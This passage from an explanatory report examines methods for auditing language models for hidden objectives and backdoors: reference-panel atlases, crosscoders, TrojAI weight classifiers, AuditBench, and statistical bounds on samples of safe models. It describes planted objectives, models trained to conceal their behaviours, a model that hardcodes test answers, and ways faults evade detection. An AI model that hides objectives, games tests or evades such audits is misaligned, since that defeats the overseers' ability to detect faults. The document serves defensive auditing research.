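ĥᵢ(x) = Dᵢ z(x)

The j-th number in the code stands for the same feature in every model, and the j-th column of Dᵢ is the direction that model i uses for it. Training minimises the sum, over the panel, of each model's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Averaged over the text, this is

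FVU = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the model's average activation vector. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. After training, another language model proposes a description of each feature from the passages that activate it most. Wu and Che treat these descriptions as hypotheses that need checking, but the checking has to happen only once for the whole atlas.

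When a new model arrives, the auditor leaves the atlas unchanged and does the following:

1. Run the panel and the new model on the same neutral text, and compute the code z(x) from the panel's activations alone.
2. Fit one matrix D★ that predicts the new model's activations h★(x) from z(x).
3. Compute the remainder r(x) = h★(x) − D★z(x), which is the part of the new model's activations that the panel did not predict.
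4. Train a second sparse dictionary on the remainder.

The columns of D★ show how strongly the new model uses each feature that already has a description. The second dictionary contains candidates for inspection, which the auditor has to interpret from scratch.

Suppose that in the invented weapons example, the atlas has a weapons feature and a chemistry feature, with codes (5, 0) for the war novel, (0, 5) for the chemistry homework and (5, 5) for the bomb instructions. A new model has three neurons, and its activations for these prompts are (3, 4, 0), (−4, 3, 0) and (−1, 7, 0). A matrix D★ with columns (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) predicts all three exactly, so the remainder is zero. For a fourth prompt, which mentions a brand of dessert, the panel's code is (0, 0), but the new model produces (0, 0, 6). D★ predicts (0, 0, 0), so the remainder is the whole vector, and the second dictionary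 would learn a feature along the third neuron.

### Two models outside the panel

Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. They built two atlases of 65,536 features, each from a panel of four models. Atlas A leaves out Mistral and atlas B leaves out Qwen, so each of these two models can be compared as a new model for one atlas and a panel member of the other.

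The table shows how good the fit was by giving the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the rise in a model's prediction loss when its activations were replaced with the reconstructed ones.

| Model | FVU in the panel | FVU outside it | Rise in loss in the panel | Rise in loss outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Wu and Che also report the KL divergence between the original predictions and those made from reconstructed activations. Mistral's was 0.43 outside the panel, about the same as OLMo-2's inside it. Qwen's rose from about 0.18 inside the panel to 1.25 outside it. They conclude that the other four models leave much of Qwen uncovered. Atlas A predicts Qwen's behaviour well, so they reject the explanation that this kind of dictionary fits Qwen badly.

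That reply leaves out one difference between the two conditions. The encoder reads Qwen's own activations when Qwen is in the panel, but otherwise the code comes only from the other models. Any model would probably fit worse outside the panel for this reason. Ognev and colleagues measured this effect with a shared dictionary for smaller models. When they attached a new model by fitting only a decoder, as Wu and Che do, the dictionary explained 79.5% as much variance as the model's own dictionary in one case and 88.1% in another. Fitting an encoder as well raised these figures to 98.4% and 97.2%, so the frozen dictionary could express most of what the decoder alone had missed. Some of the remainder in an atlas audit may likewise come from the method, although we can't tell how much from these experiments.

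Mistral had the same disadvantage but fitted much better than Qwen, so Qwen probably does differ more from its panel. The decoders also suggest this. Wu and Che compared how strongly each new model and each panel model use the atlas's features, and the average cosine similarity (1 for identical proportions) was 0.71 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen.

The shared features also had causal effects in models that weren't used to find them. Wu and Che identified the atlas features whose activity differed most when the same harmful prompts were followed by refusal rather than compliance, then added the corresponding columns of D★ to the new model's activations. Adding ten such features raised Mistral's refusals on 100 harmful prompts from 28% to 58% and Qwen's from 74% to 98%, while neither model refused any of 100 harmless prompts. This is good evidence that a panel can locate directions related to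 refusal in a new model, but it doesn't establish whether the model normally relies on those directions when it refuses.

### Three planted objectives

To test the second dictionary, Wu and Che planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen with LoRA, which changes a model by training a small addition to its weights. The three objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse; to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles (the small circles that ancient astronomers used to explain the motion of the planets); and to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the god of a parody religion.

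For each altered model, they fitted D★ on neutral text, then collected answers that showed the objective and answers to matched control prompts. They trained the second dictionary on the remainders from these answers and ranked its entries by how much more active they were on the answers showing the objective than on the control answers. For Mistral, they also trained two baselines. One was an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the altered model. The other was a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models, trained on the altered model and Llama.

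| Method | Data needed for each new model | Average rank of the best entry about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reference atlas | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 |

The atlas ranked the planted objective first in all six runs, three for each model family. Its data figure excludes the 150 million tokens used to build each atlas, but auditors can reuse an atlas for many audits. Wu and Che think the atlas did better because D★ removes features for common words and chat formatting, which frees places in the dictionary for the objective.

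Differences in training data may also have contributed. The atlas's second dictionary was trained only on transcripts of the objective and the controls. The baselines needed 400 million tokens, most of which presumably came from elsewhere, so the objective was probably a much smaller part of their training data. Once found, the baselines' best entries separated the objective from the controls at least as well as the atlas's did. The median ratio of their activity on the two sets was 9.7 for the autoencoder and 10.7 for the crosscoder, against 8.5 for the atlas. Wu and Che also report that D★ fit the altered Mistral much better than the original, leaving only 0.117 of the variance unexplained compared with 0.59. The reason for this discrepancy is unclear.

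More importantly, the search was not blind, because the transcripts already showed the objective. An auditor could have discovered it by reading them. The experiment shows that the method can find the internal features behind a behaviour someone has already seen, but not that it would reveal an objective nobody suspects.

Wu and Che also tested whether the features they found cause the behaviour. They pushed the model's activations away from the top six directions while it wrote its answers. At the strongest setting, the share of answers expressing the objective fell from 100% to zero, and the control answers still showed no sign of it. Changing only the activations for the prompt had no effect. They warn that such interventions can make answers generic, and they recommend this one for diagnosis rather than repair.

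### Comparing a model with one other model

A crosscoder needs only one other model as its reference. As in the atlas, each feature has a direction in each model, d_A and d_B. To find features that belong mainly to model A, researchers compute

‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means the feature helps reconstruct A's activations but not B's, and 0.5 means it matters equally to both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that training biases this measure towards 0.5, because a shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error of both models. In their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most skewed towards Llama averaged only 0.89.

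Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative to the standard crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model, here 5%. During training, a feature reserved for model A cannot contribute to model B's reconstruction, so training does not push it to become shared. On artificial data with 102 known exclusive concepts, this version recovered more of them than the standard crosscoder but usually produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for an audit, since researchers can test a false alarm and discard it.

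With real models, they found a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. They had not known about this behaviour beforehand, so finding it is better evidence of discovery than finding the planted objectives. When they strengthened the feature, GPT-OSS cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

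Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones were unstable. In five training runs with different seeds and sizes of the reserved part, the Communist Party feature always appeared, but features for narrower pro-China positions appeared in only two or three, so an auditor who trained a single crosscoder could easily miss them. A difference between two models also doesn't show which one is unusual. With several reference models, the auditor can see whether the feature is missing from most of them or only from one.

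### Comparing a model with its own past

An auditor can also compare a model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy of its weights saved before some stage of training. The two copies share an architecture and earlier training, so any differences came from the training in between. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that researchers have used such comparisons to study models with planted backdoors, and that Anthropic used them to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at recognising tests during training. They suggest the method might have caught the excessive flattery that an update introduced into GPT-4o in 2025.

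This comparison treats everything in the earlier checkpoint as normal. If a supplier planted a backdoor before that point, both copies contain it and the comparison shows no difference. The comparison also requires access to the earlier checkpoint, which outside auditors often lack. In preliminary tests of crosscoders on a model before and after further training, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem that earlier researchers had also reported. They don't yet know why crosscoders struggle to isolate features exclusive to one model in this setting.

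A panel of other developers' models could reveal a fault that was already in an earlier checkpoint of the audited model, if the panel members don't share it. The checkpoint is better for showing what a particular round of training changed. An auditor with access to both would benefit from using both, because they provide different baselines.

### Learning from many clean and tampered models

Another approach is to collect many models known to be clean and many that someone has deliberately tampered with, compute statistics from their weights, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme on trojans (backdoors that a secret trigger activates) that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran for several years from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's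 final report, describes the results.

One team's detector computed features of each layer, such as the mean, the variance, the largest weight and the singular values (which measure how strongly the layer can stretch its input in different directions). The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the features must not depend on it. The classifier then used these features to produce a suspicion score. The programme judged detectors mainly by the probability that a random tampered model gets a higher score than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This detector achieved between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, language tasks and game-like environments, but only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on a third round of malware models.

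Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set, and gets much worse on large ones. A large network doing a simple task has many spare weights in which a trojan can hide. The detectors also tended to overfit to the round they were trained for, and methods for images often failed on text. The programme had more success with large models by searching for the trigger itself, but this takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

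In a further test, four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose trojans worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable trojans, the detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a round on question answering, scores usually dropped only slightly for weaker trojans. Still, an auditor can't assume that a detector will recognise tampering that differs from its training examples.

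A reference panel needs no examples of tampering, which is an advantage when the kind of fault is unknown. But the panel only shows that the new model is different, whereas a classifier can learn from labelled examples which differences matter and ignore harmless variation.

### How well do auditors find hidden behaviours?

None of these results shows how often an auditor who doesn't know what to look for would identify a problem. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), tests this directly, though without a reference panel. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some invent citations about AI safety. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

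The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target model and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model generated many varied passages for the target to continue.

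Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without them and 8 of 16 with them. But with the best tool, which did not read any activations, it succeeded in 15 of 16. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

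Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing agent often failed to guess correctly even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

A panel might help with this difficulty by shortening the list of active features to follow up. Many of those features are ordinary, and an auditor could set aside the ones the panel shares. But features for programming formats are ordinary too, so a panel could just as easily have removed the useful clue. An atlas audit of these 56 models would provide the blind test missing from Wu and Che's experiment.

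Even that test might be too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that an agent that compared activations before and after such training inferred the training's subject much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A fault that develops gradually over ordinary training may leave a less distinct trace.

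### An outlier need not be unsafe

Wu and Che also found a deviation in Qwen that is hard to judge. They trained second dictionaries for the unaltered Mistral and Qwen and compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones. Using the atlas, they found shared features in both models for subjects such as protest, surveillance and elections. Qwen's remainder also contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and arguments that put law and order above individual rights.

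These features affected what Qwen wrote. Qwen refused to engage with every prompt in one politically sensitive set, and it framed every answer in a set about social issues around law and order. When Wu and Che suppressed the features, the refusals fell to 64% and the law-and-order framing to 42%. Suppressing them had essentially no effect on answers to 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather.

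The result shows that Qwen handles these subjects differently from the panel, but not which way is better. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo all come from Western developers. Wu and Che acknowledge that if the panel had included models closer to Qwen, the atlas might have absorbed the same features, and the second dictionary would not have contained them. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, they found a feature for American exceptionalism that only Llama had. With a mostly Chinese panel, an auditor might have flagged Llama for that feature and treated Qwen's politics as normal.

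Whether a political slant makes a model unsafe depends on its intended use and on standards that must come from outside the panel. A slant towards law and order might be a serious defect in a tool for journalists but irrelevant in one for writing code.

The strength of shared features can also mislead an auditor. Wu and Che suggest that weak use of a safety-related atlas feature may point to a missing or altered safety mechanism. In atlas A, the strength of a feature about phishing and other harmful requests was 0.13 for Qwen and 0.49 for Mistral. But Qwen's strength for a feature about robots was also low, at 0.14, so the low values probably reflect the scale of Qwen's activations. An auditor who read the 0.13 as a sign of weak safeguards would have been wrong, because Qwen refused harmful prompts far more often than Mistral did before any intervention.

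Some outliers can cause harm even though nobody planted them. TrojAI's detectors often flagged clean models that had picked up a false shortcut from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans, because an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. They were false alarms in a search for tampering, but a safety auditor would want to know about them. Auditors should therefore test what an unusual feature does and base their verdict on the results.

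### A normal reading is not clearance

Wu and Che acknowledge that a mechanism present in every panel model becomes part of the norm. AISI found a tendency to cheat on cybersecurity tasks in all five models it tested, and a panel made up of those models would treat that tendency as normal. The atlas might still contain a feature for it, which someone reading the descriptions could notice, but the comparison would give the auditor no reason to look. This situation is more likely when models' failures are correlated than when they are independent.

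A fault can also be an unusual connection between ordinary features. One group of AuditBench models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaves normally with everyone else. A panel of recent models would probably have a feature for Anthropic and another for praise, so neither would stand out. None of the tools that read activations helped the agent find this behaviour. Ognev and colleagues found only moderate agreement in what shared features do. Across pairs of models, scores for a feature's effect on the output had an average correlation of 0.48.

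The fitted matrix D★ can also hide a difference. Suppose a new model has an extra direction that activates whenever a text mentions regulation, and the panel has an ordinary feature for regulation. If the fitting text mentions regulation often enough, D★ will predict the extra direction from the panel's feature, leaving nothing in the remainder. Wu and Che avoided this with the planted objectives by fitting D★ on neutral text, but an auditor who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is about can't be sure which text is neutral.

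Faults that appear only on rare inputs are the hardest to see, because they barely change the FVU, just as they barely change average neighbour overlap. Scale the activations so that their average squared distance from the mean is 1. A deviation ten times the typical size then has a squared size of 100. If it occurs on one input in a million, it adds

100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001

to the unexplained variance. Wu and Che's atlases leave between 0.31 and 0.73 unexplained. For the two models outside the panel, this figure also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for Mistral and 0.05 for Qwen. The effect of the rare deviation is hundreds of times smaller than that variation.

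The auditor would probably never see the deviation. The 52,622 text positions used to fit D★ for Mistral have about a 5% chance of including even one such input. Qwen's second dictionary was trained on about two million positions, which would contain two such inputs on average, and training is unlikely to produce a dictionary entry for something that appears only twice.

If the input did occur, looking at the largest remainders instead of the average would help, because its squared remainder would be around 100 while the average is below 1. But catching it in deployment would require running the whole panel alongside the new model on every request. An attacker could also plant a fault that causes a smaller deviation.

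A sparse autoencoder may not learn a feature for a trojan's trigger, even when researchers know what the trigger is. TrojAI's evaluators trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a trojan that the word "playfully" activates. They compared the features active in passages with and without the trigger, both in this model and in a clean one. The differences they found also appeared between harmless passages, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned a feature for the trojan. In theory, cryptographic methods can also hide some kinds of tampering from every efficient test.

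### Choosing and reporting the panel

The panel should consist of models that people have studied closely, including for faults, so that the audit doesn't rely on a norm nobody has checked. Finding a feature in four models is informative about safety only if someone has established what the feature does in at least some of them.

The members should also come from different developers and, as far as possible, from different training data and countries. If they were all closely related, an auditor would miss the faults they share. But related models can help show where a deviation comes from. For the Qwen case, an auditor could use one panel without any Chinese models and another that includes several. If the law-and-order features were in the remainder only for the first panel, they would probably be common to a wider group of models. If they were in both remainders, they would more likely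 be specific to Qwen.

The reference models should also be about as capable as the model being audited. Wu and Che's models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters. If an auditor compared a frontier model with them, it would have many features they lack simply because it can do more, and the auditor could miss a dangerous one among them. Other frontier models would make a suitable panel, but the method needs access to every member's activations, and competing companies rarely share those. A developer could use its own earlier models, but these are the most likely to share the new model's faults. An outside body with access to several companies' models could build a better panel.

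The auditor should choose the panel, the layer and the text before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wanted a favourable report could remove an awkward finding by adding a model with the same feature to the panel. The auditor should also test each panel member as if it were the new model, as was done with Mistral and Qwen, to show readers how far an ordinary model deviates. Four or five models give only a rough estimate of the normal range, too rough for a meaningful p-value.

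Wu and Che provide a template for reporting a finding. It includes a one-sentence claim, whether the feature belongs to the atlas or the remainder, the passages that activate it, the difference in behaviour, the effect of changing the feature and any side effects. It also covers the scope, meaning the panel, the text, the layer and the open questions. This is a good basis for reporting what an audit found. An auditor reporting a normal result should also state how much of the model's activity the atlas left unexplained and how common a behaviour could be without appearing in the text.

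Other people should be able to repeat the comparison. Wu and Che withheld their political prompts because publishing them could spread sensitive material and put collaborators at risk, but they offer the prompts on request to researchers with a documented audit use. In a formal audit, the auditor could give such prompts to a second team, which could repeat the comparison with a panel it chose itself.

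## What can a sample of safe models show about the next one?

To avoid the work of auditing a model against a reference panel, a developer might argue that if 20 well-trained models have turned out safe, the next one will probably be safe too. The strength of this argument is easy to calculate if the models are a random sample, but much harder to judge otherwise.

### Twenty models and no failures

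Suppose that a proportion p of all well-trained models would fail a safety test, and that an auditor draws n of them at random. Each model passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a sample without failures would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 models the bound is about 14%, and for 300 it is about 1%. When n is large, the formula is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug companies use the same rule when a side effect never occurs in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't occur in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the choice of confidence level may matter in small early trials. At 99% confidence, the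 bound for 20 safe models is 21%.

The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. For a forecast, an auditor who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely can use Laplace's rule of succession. After n safe models, it puts the probability that the next one fails at 1/(n + 2), or about 4.5% when n is 20.

An auditor who gives a million prompts to each of 20 models still has a sample of only 20 models. But poor testing weakens the bound, because some of the models that passed may be unsafe. The AuditBench agent had a 58% success rate with its best tool. If an auditor's tests caught unsafe models at that rate, 20 passing models would support a bound of about 24% instead of 14%.

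All these figures assume that the models are independent draws from one population, and that the next model comes from the same population.

### What dependence does to the bound

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two models, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives how this correlation reduces the amount of information in a sample. The variance of the observed failure rate is

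p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent models, it would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so m is the effective sample size. Twenty models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones. Putting 1.9 into the formula for the bound raises it from 14% to about 79%.

| Correlation ρ | Effective size of 20 models | Bound from 20 models | Bound from 300 models |
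|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 35% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 79% | 78% |

Collecting more models barely helps when ρ is 0.5, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models there are (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes each model's tendency to err as a mix of a factor shared by all the models and noise specific to that model. This explains the limit, because adding models averages out the noise but not the shared factor.

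These bounds are rough because the effective sample size is derived from the variance of an average, and the probability of seeing no failures depends on more than that variance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all 20 models share a single outcome, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. The correlation is then 0.5, but the exact bound is 90%. If the failure rate instead varies smoothly between groups of models, following a beta distribution, the same correlation gives a bound of 67%, which is still too high to be reassuring.

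Measured correlations between language models are not far from 0.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. The first five provided 1.96, and adding more models at the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models that searched for software packages containing cryptography.

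However, these studies measure correlation between models' answers across questions, while the bound depends on the correlation between safety verdicts on whole models. Two models could often err on the same questions and still differ in whether they are safe overall. Estimating ρ for whole models would require many separate groups of models, but we can observe only one AI industry. The measured correlations make independence hard to believe, but they are not estimates of the ρ in the formula.

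### Where the dependence comes from

One source of shared errors is the public web text most developers train on. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that both developers' models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. Shared biases in the training data would explain this, but so would flawed questions or widespread misconceptions, and 46 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

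Models built with similar methods also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated how the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer varies with what the models have in common. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture was associated with an increase of 7.6 percentage points, and a shared developer with an increase of 6.6. Models of similar size also chose the same wrong answer more often. These associations don't isolate the effect of architecture, because models with the same architecture often share training data too.

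Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that this can pass on unintended traits. Outsiders cannot easily tell how common distillation is among commercial models, though the models' behaviour sometimes suggests an undisclosed connection. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Distillation or a shared base model could explain the match.

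There are far fewer separate lineages than models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models that descend from one checkpoint, Qwen-2.5-7B, through further training or by merging the weights of several models. If all 143 were safe, an auditor who treated them as independent would report an upper bound of about 2% on the share of unsafe models. Counting them as one lineage would raise that bound to 95%.

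Models from the same family also tend to behave alike. For each of 163 models, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identified the other model with the most similar distribution of single-token answers. The two came from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of 305 models from their behaviour alone. The tree grouped models from the same family together, and the method can also reveal connections that developers have not documented. An auditor could use such a tree to avoid counting related models as independent evidence.

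Dependence among the earlier models is less damaging if the next model shares whatever makes them alike. The 143 Qwen descendants are weak evidence about models in general, but if all of them were safe, a 144th made in the same way would probably be safe too. A defender of the argument from convergence can reply that the models are correlated because they have something in common, and that the next model will have it as well. The argument then depends on whether the next model does have it.

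### Ranking a new model against the others

Statisticians have a test for whether a new item belongs with a reference set. An auditor gives every model a score, such as how well a reference atlas predicts its activations, and checks where the new model ranks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this kind of test, which belongs to a family of methods called conformal inference. If low scores are the unusual ones, the p-value is

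(1 + number of reference models that score no higher than the new one) / (n + 1)

The test assumes that the n reference models and the new model are exchangeable, meaning that a model's identity and place in the order carry no information about its score. If so, and if there are no ties, the new model is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It therefore has the lowest score with probability 1/(n + 1), which is also the smallest possible p-value. The auditor needs at least 19 reference models to reach a p-value of 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. With the four-model panels described earlier, even a new model with the lowest score would get a p-value of 0.2.

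The auditor needs more models than this, because they cannot use the same models to construct the score and to do the ranking. An atlas built from four models would need another 19 for calibration.

Bates and colleagues also warn that the guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets. Suppose many auditors each draw 19 models and raise an alarm when a new model scores below all of them. Their average false alarm rate is 5%, but about one auditor in seven draws a set that gives a rate above 10%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that most auditors can rely on with their own reference set, but using it means missing more outliers.

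If many new models share one reference set, an unlucky set distorts all their p-values together. With large numbers of both, and three times as many new models as reference models, a standard way of combining the p-values gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.

As in a panel audit, a normal result is not clearance, and an outlier need not be unsafe.

### Fifty runs of the same small models

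Exchangeability is easiest to defend when models differ only in their random seed, because an auditor learns nothing from knowing which seed a model came from. Repeated training runs are therefore the closest thing to a real population of language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new runs of the Pythia models and analysed them together with the five original ones, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same collection of English text, but the seed determined the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

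Most of what the researchers measured was stable across training runs. Runs of the same size usually reached similar accuracy and passed through the same phases of training at about the same time. Linear probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, worked about equally well on every run. The runs therefore held similar amounts of linguistic information, but the researchers didn't test whether a probe trained on one run would work on another.

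The runs agreed less on individual answers. Their Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer on about 62%. Two models from the same recipe can therefore have nearly equal scores and still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

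Gender bias was the closest thing to a safety property in the study. Scores on the bias tests varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models differ less than their scores do.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, from seeds 3 and 4, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. An auditor who had studied only the 40 smaller runs would have seen no outliers and reported an upper bound of about 7% on the outlier rate, but the rate among the ten runs at the next size up was 20%.

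This could be chance. If all 50 runs were exchangeable, the probability that both outliers would be among the ten largest is (10 × 9)/(50 × 49), or about 3.7%. The probability that both would be the same size, whichever size it was, is about 18%. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that instability increases with size, so a lack of outliers at one size may not extend to the next.

Measuring the large runs directly was more informative than extrapolating from the small ones. Statistics of the two runs' weights, such as their variance, departed from the normal course of training long before accuracy fell. But reliably predicting a run's final accuracy from these statistics took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

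### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Average accuracy can hide large differences between seeds in a single ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every question in the training data fitted both the correct rule of English grammar, which depends on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. The researchers then tested 80 seeds on sentences where the two rules give different results.

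With six layers, most seeds followed the correct rule and scored 100%, but some followed the shortcut and scored 0%. With three layers, scores clustered around 70% because the models were too small to learn either rule consistently. A sample of three-layer models would not have shown that some larger ones would apply the wrong rule every time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues similarly worry that training data may fit both an aligned and a misaligned solution.

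Training loss may not reveal such a split. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the top layers of each with different random weights, and trained them all further on the same mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others didn't, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster. Copies of a model three times as large all learned the format.

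Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia models with ten seeds at each size (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026). Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. Even with ten successes out of ten, the upper bound on the proportion of seeds that would fail is 26%.

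The ability appeared abruptly, between one saved checkpoint and the next. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier one recovered most of the performance. If dangerous abilities develop in this way, a model that lacks one may need only a little more training to acquire it. Small models that lack the ability would also be a poor sample for predicting whether a large model has it.

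### Is the next frontier model a random draw?

Developers release a new frontier model because it is more capable than its predecessors, often thanks to a new training method. It is therefore not a random draw from the population of well-trained models. Anyone who saw the test scores of 20 past models and the new one could probably pick out the new one, so the order of the models matters and they are not exchangeable.

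Safety results can be checked for trends over time, which wouldn't be expected if successive models were exchangeable. In AISI's simulation, the rate of supply-chain attacks rose with each of three successive OpenAI models. Three exchangeable models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence against exchangeability, but an auditor with a longer series could run a proper test. Finding no trend wouldn't establish exchangeability, because the next model might be the first to use a new method.

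The conformal test can sometimes work without exchangeability. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions to new data whose distribution differs from that of the reference data. These methods give more weight to the reference points that most resemble the new one, so an auditor could give recent, capable models more weight than old ones. But the old and new populations must overlap to some extent, so no weighting can correct for the difference if the new model is more capable than every reference model.

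A developer could instead narrow the population to versions of one model. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen suggests a way to do this, since repeating a late stage of training is much cheaper than repeating all of it. A developer could run the safety training of one frontier model 59 times with different seeds. If all 59 versions passed, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs would produce a failing model. These runs would be exchangeable, but they would share the same pretraining, so a fault from that stage could be present in all 59.

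## Can a property verified in one model be carried over to another?

If a new model (B) is not a random draw from a population of safe models, a developer can instead compare it with a single model (A) that has already been checked. The guarantee then combines a result verified in A with a bound on how far B differs from A. If the difference is too small to overturn the result, the result also holds in B.

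### The bound for a linear probe

The simplest case is a monitor. Suppose an auditor has checked a linear probe on model A and wants to use it on model B without labelling any new data. Let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be the two models' activations for a prompt x. The probe has a weight vector w of length 1, and it flags x if w·h_A(x) is above a threshold. A map T, fitted on texts that both models have read, translates B's activations into A's space with an error of

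e(x) = T(h_B(x)) − h_A(x)

The bound takes four steps:

1. On B's translated activations, the probe's score is w·h_A(x) + w·e(x), so translation changes the score by w·e(x).
2. Because w has length 1, this change can't exceed ‖e(x)‖, the length of the error.
3. The probe's margin on x is the distance between A's score and the threshold. The verdict stays the same wherever ‖e(x)‖ is below the margin.
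4. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has an average of μ can reach c or more at most a fraction μ/c of the time. Here the quantity is ‖e(x)‖² and c is the square of the margin.

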